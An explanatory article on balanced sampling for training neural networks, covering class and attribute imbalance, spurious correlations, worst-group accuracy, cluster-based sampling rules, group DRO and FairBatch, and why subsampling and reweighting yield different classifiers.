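# Balanced sampling across clusters and groups in neural network training

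## How frequent patterns come to dominate a trained network

Balanced sampling is a way of choosing the examples used to train a neural network. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which are set during training by comparing the network's outputs with known answers. The examples nearly always come in uneven amounts. A collection of animal photographs, for instance, has far more dogs than otters, and most of its camels stand on sand. Random draws from such a collection include common patterns much more often than rare ones, and a network trained on them tends to be accurate on the common cases and unreliable on the rest. Balanced sampling divides the data into parts and draws equal or nearly equal numbers of examples from each. People use it to improve accuracy on rare cases and, when the parts correspond to groups of people, to improve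 fairness.

Here, a group is a subset of the data on which someone measures the network's accuracy separately, such as camels on grass or loan applicants under 25.

### Standard training and the pull of each group

A loss function ℓ scores each prediction: the worse the prediction, the higher the loss. Standard training, also known as empirical risk minimisation, looks for the parameters θ that give the lowest average loss over all n training examples:

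L(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is an input, yᵢ its label and f_θ the network. At each step of the search, the computer draws a mini-batch, which is a small random set of examples, and calculates the gradient of its average loss. The gradient is a list with one number per parameter, showing how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased. The computer then moves the parameters a small distance in the direction opposite to the gradient. One pass through the whole data set is an epoch.

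The average contains a weighting that nobody chose. If group g supplies a share p_g of the draws, and L_g is the average loss within that group, then the expected gradient is

∇L = Σ_g p_g ∇L_g

so each group pulls on the parameters in proportion to its share of the draws.

Suppose that 95% of the examples belong to a large group and 5% to a small one, and that the network could use a shortcut, such as identifying a bird by its background. The shortcut lowers the loss by 0.2 on the large group, where bird and background match, and raises it by 2.0 on the small group, where they do not. If examples are drawn at random, the average change in loss is 0.95 × (−0.2) + 0.05 × 2.0 = −0.09. The network learns the shortcut because it lowers the average loss, even though the harm to each example in the small group is ten times the benefit to each example in the large one. If each group supplies half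 the draws, the change is 0.5 × (−0.2) + 0.5 × 2.0 = +0.9, so training discourages the shortcut. The change becomes positive once the small group supplies more than one draw in eleven, so partial rebalancing would be enough in this case.

The scenery here is a spurious feature, meaning it goes with the label in most training examples but does not determine it. The arithmetic is simplified because it treats the shortcut as a single choice with a fixed penalty. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) showed in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* that a large enough network can keep the shortcut and memorise the exceptions. A later section covers this case.

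### Common patterns first

Shares matter most at the start of training. Francazi, Baity-Jesi and Lucchi (2022), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Learning Dynamics under Class Imbalance*, split the loss into one part per class and worked out when a small step lowers both parts at once. The loss of the rare class falls only if

1 + C cos α > 0

where α is the angle between the gradients of the two classes, and C is the length of the common class's gradient divided by that of the rare class's. Early on, C is proportional to the imbalance. If it starts at 60, then any angle above about 91 degrees makes the rare class worse, which means that a very slight conflict between the classes is enough. In an experiment with a ratio of 60 to 1, the network soon classified every example of the common class correctly, while its accuracy on the rare class sat at zero. The rare class improves only when the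 common class fits well enough for its gradient to shrink.

*Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (2024) offers a complementary explanation, based on simple linear networks whose training can be solved exactly. Early in training, these networks give nearly the same answer to every input. That answer is the best constant guess, and when classes are uneven it leans heavily towards the common class. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) shows that performance on rare classes also worsens early in training on handwritten digits. Two of the four digit classes had ten times as many examples as the others. Under standard training, the loss on the rare digits rose at first, and accuracy on them began to improve only after about 100 steps. When the rare digits were given more weight, the losses on rare and common digits fell together.

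Random mini-batches also put small groups at a disadvantage. With batches of 32, a group that makes up 5% of the data is missing from about one batch in five, and a group that makes up 1.2% is missing from about two in three. Francazi and colleagues found that this makes the direction of the rare class's gradient noisier from step to step. Rescaling the two classes' gradients to equal length removed the initial drop when every step used the full data set, but not when the batches were small.

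*When majority rules, minority loses* (Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues, 2025) measured how many more epochs the minority needed to reach 90% training accuracy than the dataset as a whole. It needed 45% more on satellite images, where bluish pictures made up about 3% of the data, and 416% more on census records, where the 3% minority consisted of high-income women. The delay therefore seems to depend on more than the minority's share of the data, though the two experiments also used different kinds of network. The paper also proves a theorem that explains why the problem is easy to miss. When the minority contributes little to the loss, each solution for the full data lies very close to a solution for the majority alone. In one image task the two differed by only 0.6% of the length of the parameter vector, yet training took 469 epochs to get from one to the other.

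Given time, a network usually fits its rare training examples as well, but this does not guarantee accuracy on new ones. Mustapha, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of Class Imbalance on the Learning Dynamics*, trained small networks on 30 two-class data sets. In most of them, training accuracy on the rare class fell to zero in the first epochs and later recovered, but test accuracy generally stayed lower for the rare class than for the common one. One data set with a ratio of 110 to 1 had no such trouble, because its two classes lay far apart and did not compete. Another, with a ratio of 111 to 1 but about 1,290 rare examples, avoided the early collapse, while a set with a ratio of 36 to 1 but only seven rare examples did not. Seven examples leave only one or two for testing, so that set's test score is weak evidence. Imbalance does the most damage when fitting one group interferes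 with fitting another and the smaller group also has few examples in absolute terms.

### Kinds of skew

"Imbalance" covers several situations that call for different corrections. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, separate them by treating an input as a set of core features, which determine the label, plus attributes, such as a background or a person's sex, which do not. The probability that a model assigns to label y then splits into three factors:

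P(y | x) = [P(core | y) / P(core)] × [P(a | y, core) / P(a | core)] × P(y)

*Class imbalance* means that some labels are rare. It distorts the last factor, so the model favours frequent labels whatever the input. Fraud detection is the usual example.

*Attribute imbalance* means that a subgroup within a class is rare, as when a set of chest X-rays includes few from young patients. *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024) points out that the attribute need not predict the label. The model is less confident on these cases simply because few of them appeared in training.

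A *spurious correlation* arises when some combinations of label and attribute are rare. For example, blond men may be scarce in a data set that has plenty of men and blond people. Like attribute imbalance, a spurious correlation acts on the middle factor, but here the attribute becomes a misleading clue to the label.

Equalising the classes does not remove a spurious correlation. If 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land, the background still predicts the correct class 95% of the time in a sample with equal numbers of each. Joint balancing removes the correlation by evening out the combinations of label and attribute, which makes the two statistically independent in the training data. Yang and colleagues add a case that no sampling scheme can fix, in which an attribute is absent from the training data.

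### Clusters in place of groups

All of this assumes that someone has recorded the attribute. Often nobody has, and an algorithm must look for groups in the data, usually by comparing embeddings. An embedding is the list of numbers by which a network represents an example, and similar examples tend to have embeddings that are close together. The most common algorithm, k-means, places k centres among the embeddings, assigns each example to the nearest centre, and moves each centre to the mean of its examples. It repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing, and the resulting sets are called clusters. A cluster used in place of an unrecorded group is a pseudo-group, which may not match any group that people care about.

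### Measures of success and fairness

Average accuracy can stay high when a model fails on a small group, since errors on a group with 1% of the test examples can lower it by at most one percentage point. Worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on whichever group the model handles worst, exposes such failures. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) reports both measures for networks that correctly classified at least 99.9% of the training examples in every group. On a test of hair colour, the networks scored 94.8% on average but 41.1% on the worst group.

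Fairness criteria compare groups with one another. Write A for membership of a demographic group, Y for the true label and Ŷ for the prediction. Demographic parity requires predictions to be independent of membership:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

A bank satisfies demographic parity by approving the same fraction of applicants from each group. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, raise two objections to this criterion. The bank could meet it by approving qualified applicants from one group and unqualified ones from another, which may happen unintentionally when it has little data on the second group. The criterion also rules out a perfect predictor if repayment rates differ between the groups.

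They propose equalised odds instead, which asks for independence among people with the same true label:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1

Among applicants who would repay, the chance of approval is then the same in both groups, and the same holds among applicants who would default. A perfect predictor meets this criterion, but so does a model that rejects everyone. Such a model also satisfies demographic parity, so neither criterion is very informative without an accuracy figure.

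### Four standard test sets

Much of the evidence on balancing comes from four data sets. The training example counts below come from *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021). That paper's table swaps the two bird labels, so the labels here follow the construction that Sagawa and colleagues describe.

| Test set and attribute | Label | With attribute | Without attribute |
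|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: water background | Waterbird | 1,057 | 56 |
| | Landbird | 184 | 3,498 |
| CelebA: male | Blond | 1,387 | 22,880 |
| | Not blond | 66,874 | 71,629 |
| CivilComments: mentions a listed identity | Toxic | 17,784 | 12,731 |
| | Not toxic | 90,337 | 148,186 |
| MultiNLI: negation word | Contradiction | 11,158 | 57,498 |
| | Entailment | 1,521 | 67,376 |
| | Neutral | 1,992 | 66,630 |

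Sagawa and colleagues made the Waterbirds dataset by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The background matches the bird 95% of the time in the training set, while in the test set each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water. Standard training reached an average accuracy of 97.3%, with groups weighted by their training shares, and 60.0% on the worst group.

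CelebA consists of photographs of celebrities, and the task is to tell blond hair from other hair. About 24% of the women and 2% of the men are blond.

In MultiNLI, the network must decide whether the second sentence in a pair follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" and "nobody" are associated with contradiction because of how crowdworkers wrote the sentences, but they occur in only 7% of the pairs. Average accuracy was 82.5%, while accuracy on the worst group was 65.7%.

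CivilComments holds online comments that annotators marked as toxic or non-toxic. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks, pairs each label with each of eight identities that a comment may mention (male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White), which may not be the writer's own. The resulting 16 groups overlap because a comment can mention several identities. In the test data, they range from 520 toxic comments that mention other religions to 14,179 non-toxic comments that mention women. Standard training reached 92.2% accuracy on average and 56.0% on the worst group.

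These baselines depend on the experimenter's choices. Idrissi and colleagues used worst-group accuracy on held-out data to tune standard training and decide when to stop, and got 85.5% on the worst group of Waterbirds and 79.7% on that of CelebA. Part of a method's lead over a baseline of 60.0% or 41.1% may therefore come from more careful tuning.

### Origins in statistics

Survey statisticians faced the same problem long before neural networks. In stratified sampling, they divide a population into strata, such as regions, and sample each one separately. They may oversample a thinly populated region to get enough answers from it, but when they estimate a national average, they weight the strata by their true sizes. Balanced training also oversamples small groups but usually omits this weighting, so the network learns for a population whose make-up differs from that of the population the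 data came from.

Machine learning researchers applied the idea to rare classes. In 1993 Anand and colleagues noticed that the rare class produced the smaller gradient, and they changed the direction of each training step to bisect the gradients of the two classes. It proved simpler to change the data, either by undersampling, which discards examples of the common class, or by oversampling, which repeats examples of the rare class. Yang and colleagues credit the resampling and reweighting methods in their benchmark to a 2000 paper by Nathalie Japkowicz.

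Japkowicz and colleagues soon turned to imbalance within classes. A class may contain small subclusters, such as an uncommon form of a disease, that remain rare even when the classes are the same size. In 2004 Taeho Jo and Japkowicz proposed running k-means inside each class and oversampling the smaller clusters until they were the same size as the larger ones.

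## Ways to draw examples evenly

Jo and Japkowicz's rule repeats examples until every cluster is as large as the largest one, so an example from a tiny cluster may appear hundreds of times in one pass through the data. Other rules discard data instead, or only partly even out the cluster sizes.

To compare the methods, suppose there are four clusters with 9,000, 900, 90 and 10 examples, and enough computing time for 1,000 draws. Uniform random sampling from all 10,000 examples would draw about 900, 90, 9 and 1 from the respective clusters. In the formulas below, c_j is the size of cluster j, K is the number of clusters, T is the total number of draws and S_j is the number of draws from cluster j. The formulas also work for groups that people have labelled.

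### Fixed sampling rules

Subsampling cuts every cluster to the size of the smallest:

S_j = min(c_1, …, c_K)

This leaves 10 examples per cluster, or 40 out of 10,000. Using the whole budget would mean training on each of them 25 times. Waterbirds loses 95% of its training examples this way, because its smallest group has only 56.

Oversampling keeps all the data and gives each cluster the same number of draws:

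S_j = T / K

Each cluster gets 250 draws with replacement, meaning that the same example can be drawn more than once. An example in the smallest cluster appears 25 times on average, while one in the largest has about a 1 in 36 chance of appearing at all. Each cluster's share of the sample is the same as under subsampling, but the largest cluster now supplies nearly 250 different examples instead of 10.

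Equal probabilities balance the clusters only on average. A stricter method puts exactly B/K examples from each of the K clusters into every mini-batch of size B. Lloyd-Brown, Francis and colleagues (2025), in *An Attentive Representative Sample Selection Strategy Combined with Balanced Batch Training*, used this method to train a network that outlines skin lesions. They had an equal number of labelled photographs from each of seven clusters, and each batch contained one photograph from each cluster. With random batches of seven, any given cluster would have been missing from about one batch in three. On the single data set tested, the network often did better with balanced batches than without them. The method is impractical with thousands of clusters, because every batch must include examples from all of them.

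A cap avoids repetition altogether. It takes everything from the small clusters and at most n examples from each large one:

S_j = min(n, c_j), with n chosen so that Σ_j min(n, c_j) = T

In the example n is 450, and the clusters supply 450, 450, 90 and 10. The sum never falls as n rises, so a computer can find n by binary search, halving the range of candidates at each step. In *MarineSet*, Hummel, Bhulai and colleagues (2026) used this rule to cut 41 years of underwater sound recordings to 3,000 hours. Their clusters were nested inside larger clusters (see the section on image pretraining). From each cluster they kept the recordings nearest the centre, which favours typical sounds over unusual ones. They did not train a model on 3,000 randomly chosen hours for comparison, so the benefit of the cap itself is unknown.

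The tempered rule lies between proportional and equal draws:

S_j = T · c_j^α / Σ_k c_k^α

A cluster r times as large as another gets r^α times as many draws, so draws are proportional to cluster size when α is 1 and equal across clusters when α is 0. With α = 0.5, the largest cluster, which is 900 times the size of the smallest, gets 30 times as many draws. Out of 1,000 draws, the four clusters get about 690, 218, 69 and 23.

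Researchers who train models on many languages usually write the exponent as 1/τ and call τ the temperature. *Upsample or Upweight?* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of mT5, a multilingual language model trained with a temperature of 3.33, or an α of 0.3. Its training corpus has 2,733 times as much English as Swahili, but English is drawn only about 11 times as often.

| Rule | Cluster of 9,000 | Cluster of 900 | Cluster of 90 | Cluster of 10 | Average appearances of an example in the smallest cluster |
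|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 900 | 90 | 9 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Subsampling, one pass | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Cap | 450 | 450 | 90 | 10 | 1 |
| Tempered, α = 0.5 | 690 | 218 | 69 | 23 | 2.3 |
| Tempered, α = 0.2 | 438 | 276 | 174 | 112 | 11.2 |
| Equal | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 25 |

Full equality is more than joint balancing requires. To make a label Y independent of an attribute Z, it is enough to multiply the frequency of each combination by

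P(Y) P(Z) / P(Y, Z)

Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, define joint balancing by this formula. They treat subsampling, oversampling, weighted resampling and reweighting the loss as different ways of making the same change to the training distribution. In Waterbirds, each waterbird on land gets a weight of 14.7 under the formula, and each waterbird on water gets 0.27. The 4,795 training examples then count as 825 waterbirds on land, 288 on water, 2,729 landbirds on land and 953 on water. Waterbirds still make up 23% of the total, but the background no longer helps predict the type of bird.

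### Effects on the objective and on gradient noise

Since each cluster pulls on the parameters in proportion to its share of the draws, changing the draws changes the objective, as Roh, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *FairBatch*, point out. Write p_j for a cluster's true share of the data, s_j = S_j/T for its share of the draws, and L_j for its average loss. The objective is then

L_s = Σ_j s_j L_j

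instead of Σ_j p_j L_j. Under equal draws the smallest of the four clusters accounts for 25% of the objective, up from 0.1%.

Anyone who wants the original objective back can multiply the loss of each draw by w_j = p_j/s_j, because

Σ_j s_j (p_j/s_j) ∇L_j = Σ_j p_j ∇L_j

For equal draws, the four weights are 3.6, 0.36, 0.036 and 0.004. The 250 draws from the smallest cluster then count as one draw, which is what the cluster would get under proportional sampling. Survey statisticians use the same correction. With it, the sampling rule affects only the noise, or how much the gradient varies from one mini-batch to the next.

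The correction can increase the noise. If every example's gradient had length 1, the mean squared length after weighting would be Σ_j p_j²/s_j, which is 1 for proportional draws and about 3.3 for equal draws. Equal draws with the correction would reduce the noise only if rare examples had much longer gradients than common ones.

The balanced objective can be optimized either by drawing evenly from the clusters or by drawing proportionally and multiplying each loss by s_j/p_j. Li and colleagues prove that the two methods are equivalent when every step uses the full data set. They differ with small batches, because proportional sampling draws the smallest cluster only about once in 1,000 draws and then gives it a weight of 250. If all gradients have equal length before weighting, the mean squared length of the weighted gradients is 70 times as large as under even draws. Late in training, even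 draws can produce the larger mean squared length if the network has fitted the smallest cluster so well that its gradients have almost vanished.

Li and colleagues compared weighting with sampling on a model that translated English into Czech (56 million sentence pairs) and Romanian (600,000 pairs). The gradient's length varied more between batches with weighting, with a variance of 2.25 compared with 0.62 for sampling. Sampling also reduced the loss faster, though both methods eventually reached the same loss on held-out data. *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* (2021) gives a similar variance argument for why oversampling is more stable than weighting. Very large networks can depart further from this theory (see the next section).

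Faster learning on the small cluster risks overfitting, in which the network memorises its training examples and gets worse on new ones. When Li and colleagues trained a model on French and Romanian at temperatures of 3 and 5, it began to overfit Romanian before it had finished learning French. They therefore tried Cooldown, a schedule that uses a temperature of 5 for the first half of training and samples proportionally for the second. They tested it on eight languages using BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations. Cooldown scored 3.1 points higher than proportional sampling on the languages with the least data and 0.2 lower on those with the most. It matched a constant temperature of 5 on the smaller languages and beat it by 1.5 points on the largest. Another remedy is to limit how often an example may repeat, as ClusterClip does in language model training.

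### DynamiCS

*Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-Training* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed test of the tempered rule on clusters. Its method, DynamiCS, is designed for models that match images with captions, which learn from hundreds of millions of image-caption pairs collected from the web. In one such collection, some clusters had more than a million pairs and others fewer than 1,000.

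DynamiCS computes an embedding of each image with DINOv2, an existing image network, and sorts the embeddings into 50,000 clusters with k-means. It then goes through the cluster centres one at a time and merges any whose cosine similarity to a centre it has already kept is above 0.7, where 1 means that the two point in the same direction. This left 10,808 clusters. In each epoch DynamiCS draws half as many examples as the data set contains, dividing them among the clusters by the tempered rule with α = 0.2. If a cluster needs more draws than it has examples, DynamiCS repeats some of them.

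Each epoch uses a new selection of examples, so the network still trains on much of the largest cluster's variety even though that cluster gets a smaller share. In the four-cluster example, α = 0.2 gives the largest cluster 438 draws per epoch. Over ten epochs, a fixed selection would train the network on the same 438 examples, while new selections would train it on about 3,500 different ones.

Liang and colleagues compared values of α in short training runs of 106 million draws. They tested each model on ImageNet, where it had to classify photographs into 1,000 classes without having trained on ImageNet's labels. They also tested it on *Let It Wag!*, which has 290 categories that are rare in web data.

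| α | ImageNet accuracy (%) | *Let It Wag!* accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (equal draws) | 38.5 | 19.5 |
| 0.2 | 39.2 | 20.2 |
| 0.4 | 38.2 | 19.6 |
| 0.6 | 36.9 | 17.5 |
| 0.8 | 36.4 | 15.6 |
| 1.0 (proportional draws) | 33.8 | 13.4 |
| 2.0 | 19.4 | 5.1 |

Any flattening improved performance, while α = 2, which exaggerates the imbalance, hurt it badly. Liang and colleagues take the peak at 0.2 as evidence that sampling should reduce the differences between clusters without removing them. But α = 0.2 beat fully equal draws by only 0.7 points on each test, so the evidence for partial over full balancing is much weaker than the evidence for balancing at all.

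The merging step mattered more than the exact value of α. Without it, ImageNet accuracy at α = 0.2 was 34.9%, barely above the 33.8% from proportional draws. A likely reason is that k-means can split one subject into several clusters, which raises its total weight. If it splits a subject into m equal clusters, their combined weight rises by a factor of m^(1−α), so at α = 0.2 a subject split into ten clusters gets more than six times the weight it would have had in one. Varying the initial number of clusters between 10,000 and 70,000 made almost no difference, provided that merging followed.

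Longer runs separated the effect of the clusters from that of the fresh draws:

| Selection of half the data | ImageNet (%) | *Let It Wag!* (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random, fixed | 64.5 | 35.5 |
| Random, fresh each epoch | 66.2 | 36.2 |
| By cluster, fixed | 68.0 | 43.7 |
| By cluster, fresh each epoch (DynamiCS) | 69.2 | 46.5 |

Sampling by cluster produced the largest gain on the rare categories, and fresh draws added a smaller one. On LAION-400M, another web collection, DynamiCS raised accuracy from 59.8% to 65.0% on ImageNet and from 31.9% to 42.1% on *Let It Wag!*.

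DynamiCS lowered accuracy on some tasks. In the runs that reached 69.2% on ImageNet, accuracy at identifying bird species rose from 50.7% under fixed random selection to 65.2%, but accuracy at identifying car models fell from 83.7% to 74.7%. Cars may belong to the large clusters that DynamiCS cuts back, though Liang and colleagues do not test this.

They also report that DynamiCS matches a conventionally trained model, OpenCLIP, with about 3% of the graphics-processor time (299 hours against 10,736). Much of that saving comes from training mostly on small images. RECLIP is a fairer comparison for measuring what the sampling contributes, because it also uses small images but samples at random. It took 280 hours on the same data and scored 62.9% on ImageNet and 36.0% on the rare categories, against 67.5% and 45.5% for DynamiCS. Embedding and clustering added about 24 hours on the smaller of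 the two data sets, but were done only once for all runs.

### Rates that follow the loss

All of these rules set the shares from cluster sizes, but a small group may be easy to learn and a large one hard. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, uses the losses instead. It looks for the parameters that make the worst group's average loss as low as possible:

min_θ max_g L_g(θ)

Sagawa and colleagues developed a training procedure for this that suits large networks. It gives each group a weight q_g, with the weights adding up to 1, and updates them as training goes on:

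q_g ← q_g exp(η L_g) / Σ_h q_h exp(η L_h)

The constant η controls the speed. The network then takes a step to reduce Σ_g q_g L_g. On average, this step has the same effect as drawing examples from group g with probability q_g.

Suppose two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.2 and 2.0, with η = 0.01. If the losses stayed the same, the harder group would hold 86% of the weight after 100 updates and 99% after 250. Normally the harder group's loss falls as its weight grows, and the weights settle.

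Sagawa and colleagues compared group DRO with equal draws from each group, tuning both on held-out data. Worst-group accuracy was as follows:

| Test set | Standard training (%) | Equal draws (%) | Group DRO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 47.8 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 | 64.8 | 77.7 |

Equal draws achieved most of the gain on the two image tests but failed on MultiNLI. The smallest of MultiNLI's six groups makes up 0.7% of the data, so drawing equally from all six raises its share more than twentyfold. The network fitted that group extremely well at the expense of the others. Group DRO can avoid this because it shifts weight away from a group once its loss is low.

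Sagawa and colleagues prove that when the loss is convex, meaning roughly that it has a single valley, some set of fixed weights leads to the same solution as group DRO. Finding those weights is as hard as solving the original problem. The result can fail when the loss is not convex, as with neural networks. In the paper's small counterexample, group DRO reaches a worst-case loss of 0.6, while every fixed weighting ends at 1.0.

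FairBatch, the method of Roh and colleagues, changes the sampling rates once per epoch to reduce a chosen fairness gap. For equalised odds, it compares the losses of two demographic groups among examples with the same true label. If group 0 has the higher loss among people with label y, FairBatch raises that group's share of the draws for label y by a fixed step and lowers the other group's share by the same amount:

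λ_y ← λ_y + δ · sign(L_{y,0} − L_{y,1})

Here λ_y is the share of all draws that comes from group 0 with label y, and δ is the step size. The total share of each label stays the same. When there are several gaps, FairBatch adjusts only for the largest in each epoch. Group DRO is designed to lower the highest loss, whereas FairBatch is designed to equalize the losses, which can also happen if the better-off group gets worse.

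Roh and colleagues tested equal opportunity, which applies equalised odds only to people whose true label is positive. Among these people, they measured the largest difference between a group's rate of positive predictions and the overall rate, with men and women as the groups. On COMPAS, a set of criminal records for predicting reoffending, FairBatch cut this gap from 0.239 to 0.022 and accuracy stayed at 68.1%. On census records for predicting income, it cut the gap from 0.054 to 0.011 and accuracy fell by 0.1 percentage points. Subsampling the census data to equal numbers of men and women left the gap at 0.054, so unequal numbers were not its main cause.

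Subsampling did worse still at identifying gender from photographs of faces. Roh and colleagues further trained a network that was 89.3% accurate at this task, using race as the group. Accuracy fell to 59.2% with subsampling but was 89.4% with FairBatch. For estimating age, however, subsampling reduced the equalised-odds gap from 0.311 to 0.139, while FairBatch reduced it only to 0.220.

### When the loss is a poor guide

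A rule based on loss works only if the loss reflects how much more the network could learn about a group. Large networks can fit every training example, which leaves all the losses close to zero and gives group DRO no basis for favoring one group over another. Sagawa and colleagues found that, with ordinary settings, group DRO scored 41.1% on the worst group of CelebA, the same as standard training.

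Stopping training early restored the differences between groups, as did a strong penalty on large parameters, which kept the network from fitting every training example. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA rose to 88.3% with early stopping and 86.7% with the penalty. Small groups tend to do worse on new data than their training loss suggests, so a further adjustment added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a constant. On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

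*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes a similar problem when group DRO is applied only after ordinary training. By then, the losses were often so small that the parameters hardly changed. In one test where the classifier had misclassified nearly all minority examples, group DRO corrected about half of them, but accuracy on the majority groups fell.

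The opposite problem arises when a group's loss is high and cannot fall much further, perhaps because its examples are noisy or inherently ambiguous. Group DRO still keeps giving that group more weight. *CTC-DRO* (Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues, 2025) studied this in speech recognition, with languages as groups. The usual loss in this field tends to be higher for longer recordings. Spanish had many long recordings, so group DRO gave it a large weight even though it was among the languages the model handled best. For long stretches of training, nearly all the weight went to a single language.

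Compared with ordinary training, group DRO raised the error on the worst-performing language in seven of 14 settings and raised the average error in all 14. In one setting, the character error rate on the worst-performing language rose from 66.9% to 105.4%. The rate can exceed 100% because it counts extra characters as errors.

Bartelds and colleagues used batches with similar total lengths of audio and slowed the growth of weights that were already large:

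q_g ← q_g exp(η L_g / (q_g + β)) / Σ_h q_h exp(η L_h / (q_h + β))

For fixed losses, the weights now settle where each group's weight plus β, q_g + β, is proportional to its loss L_g, as long as every weight stays above zero. With β = 0.1 and two groups whose losses are 3 and 1, the weights settle at 80% and 20%, whereas ordinary group DRO would move them towards 100% and 0%. The new rule lowered the worst language's error rate in every setting, and in the setting above it fell to 48.1%. Removing the smoothing hurt results more than removing the matched batches.

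Two later papers also limit the group weights. *STaR-DRO* (2026) increases a group's weight only for its excess loss and limits the increase. On a language model with 70 billion parameters, the average loss per group was 34.4% lower than with standard group DRO. *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (2026) penalises departures from equal weights. It proves a guarantee that holds even when an adversary has corrupted some labels, but the guarantee covers only a model with a single neuron.

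Mislabelled examples are a particular danger because their loss stays high as long as the network predicts the correct label. *Sample Selection for Fair and Robust Training* (Roh et al., 2021) tested FairBatch on artificial data with 10% of the training labels flipped, all in one demographic group. FairBatch reduced the demographic parity gap from 0.300 to 0.082, but accuracy on correctly labelled test data fell from 60.0% to 52.6%.

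The standard defence against wrong labels is to discard the examples with the highest loss. This conflicts with balancing, since a small group often has high losses even when its labels are right. In COMPAS, the smallest combination of label and sex had the highest loss in every epoch, so it would have lost the most examples. Roh and colleagues therefore set a quota for each group and kept the lowest-loss examples that fitted within the quotas. On the artificial data, accuracy rose to 72.0% and the gap fell to 0.039. Their method requires knowing or estimating the fraction of labels that are correct. On COMPAS with flipped labels it also produced small gaps, but its accuracy of between 52% and 55% was little better than random guessing.

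## Why removing data and reweighting data give different networks

Subsampling and reweighting have the same balanced objective, but they can produce very different networks when the model is overparameterised, meaning large enough to fit every training example perfectly. Sagawa and colleagues showed this in 2020 on the hair-colour task of CelebA. A wide network trained on all the photographs with reweighting misclassified more than 60% of the worst group's test examples, while one trained on a balanced subsample, which kept only 3.4% of the photographs, misclassified 15.1%. They explain the difference by starting with logistic regression, a much simpler classifier that uses the same kind of loss.

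### The same limit with or without weights

Logistic regression multiplies each feature of an input x by a parameter and adds up the results to get a score, w·x. It predicts the label +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. The loss of example i is

ℓ_i = log(1 + exp(−y_i w·x_i))

The training data are separable if some w gives every example a score with the correct sign. In that case no w is best, because doubling such a w doubles every score and lowers every loss. Training therefore keeps making w longer, but the predictions depend only on the direction in which w settles.

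Write w = c·u, where c is the length of w and u is a vector of length 1. The margin of an example, m_i = y_i u·x_i, is its distance from the boundary between the two predictions. When c is large, the loss of a correctly classified example is close to exp(−c m_i). If the example has a weight ω_i, it contributes

ω_i exp(−c m_i) = exp(−c [m_i − (ln ω_i)/c])

A weight thus has the same effect as moving the example closer to the boundary by (ln ω_i)/c. For a weight of 19, the shift is 0.29 when c is 10 and 0.003 when c is 1,000. As training continues, the shift vanishes and the examples with the smallest margins dominate the loss. The direction of w then approaches the one that makes the smallest margin as large as possible:

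max_{‖w‖=1} min_i y_i (w·x_i)

The formula for the maximum-margin classifier contains no example weights. Rosset, Zhu and Hastie proved in 2004 that logistic regression approaches this classifier as a penalty on large parameters shrinks to zero. Soudry and colleagues later proved that gradient descent without a penalty also approaches it. Weighted and unweighted training therefore approach the same classifier.

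Training with oversampling also ends at the maximum-margin solution. Byrd and Lipton (2018) point out in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* that this solution depends only on where the examples lie, so repeating an example doesn't change it, but removing one can change it a great deal. Suppose one class has examples at positions 1, 2 and 4 on a line, and the other has examples at 8 and 9. The maximum-margin boundary is at 6, halfway between the nearest examples of the two classes. Counting the example at 8 a hundred times leaves the boundary at 6, but deleting the example at 4 moves it to 5.

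### Counting memorised examples

It remains to explain why the maximum-margin classifier would rely on a spurious feature. Sagawa and colleagues use the fact that it points in the same direction as the shortest w that satisfies

y_i (w·x_i) ≥ 1 for every training example i

Training thus leads to the classifier with the shortest parameter vector among all those that fit the data with this margin, and memorising examples makes that vector longer.

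In the mathematical model, each input has a core feature (the label plus noise), a spurious feature (the attribute plus noise), and N features of pure noise. When N is large, the noise patterns of any two examples are nearly orthogonal. The classifier can then memorise an example by adding a multiple of that example's noise pattern to the weight vector w, which corrects the score on that example and barely changes the scores on all others. Each memorised example adds a roughly constant amount to the squared length of w.

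Take 1,900 majority examples, whose spurious feature matches the label, and 100 minority examples, whose spurious feature points the wrong way. Suppose that the core feature is on the wrong side of the boundary for 16% of all examples, which happens when its noise has a standard deviation of 1. The classifier must memorise whatever its main feature gets wrong:

| Training data | Memorised if it relies on the core feature | Memorised if it relies on the spurious feature |
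|---|---|---|
| All 2,000 examples, weighted or not | 320 | 100 |
| Subsample of 100 majority and 100 minority examples | 32 | 100 |

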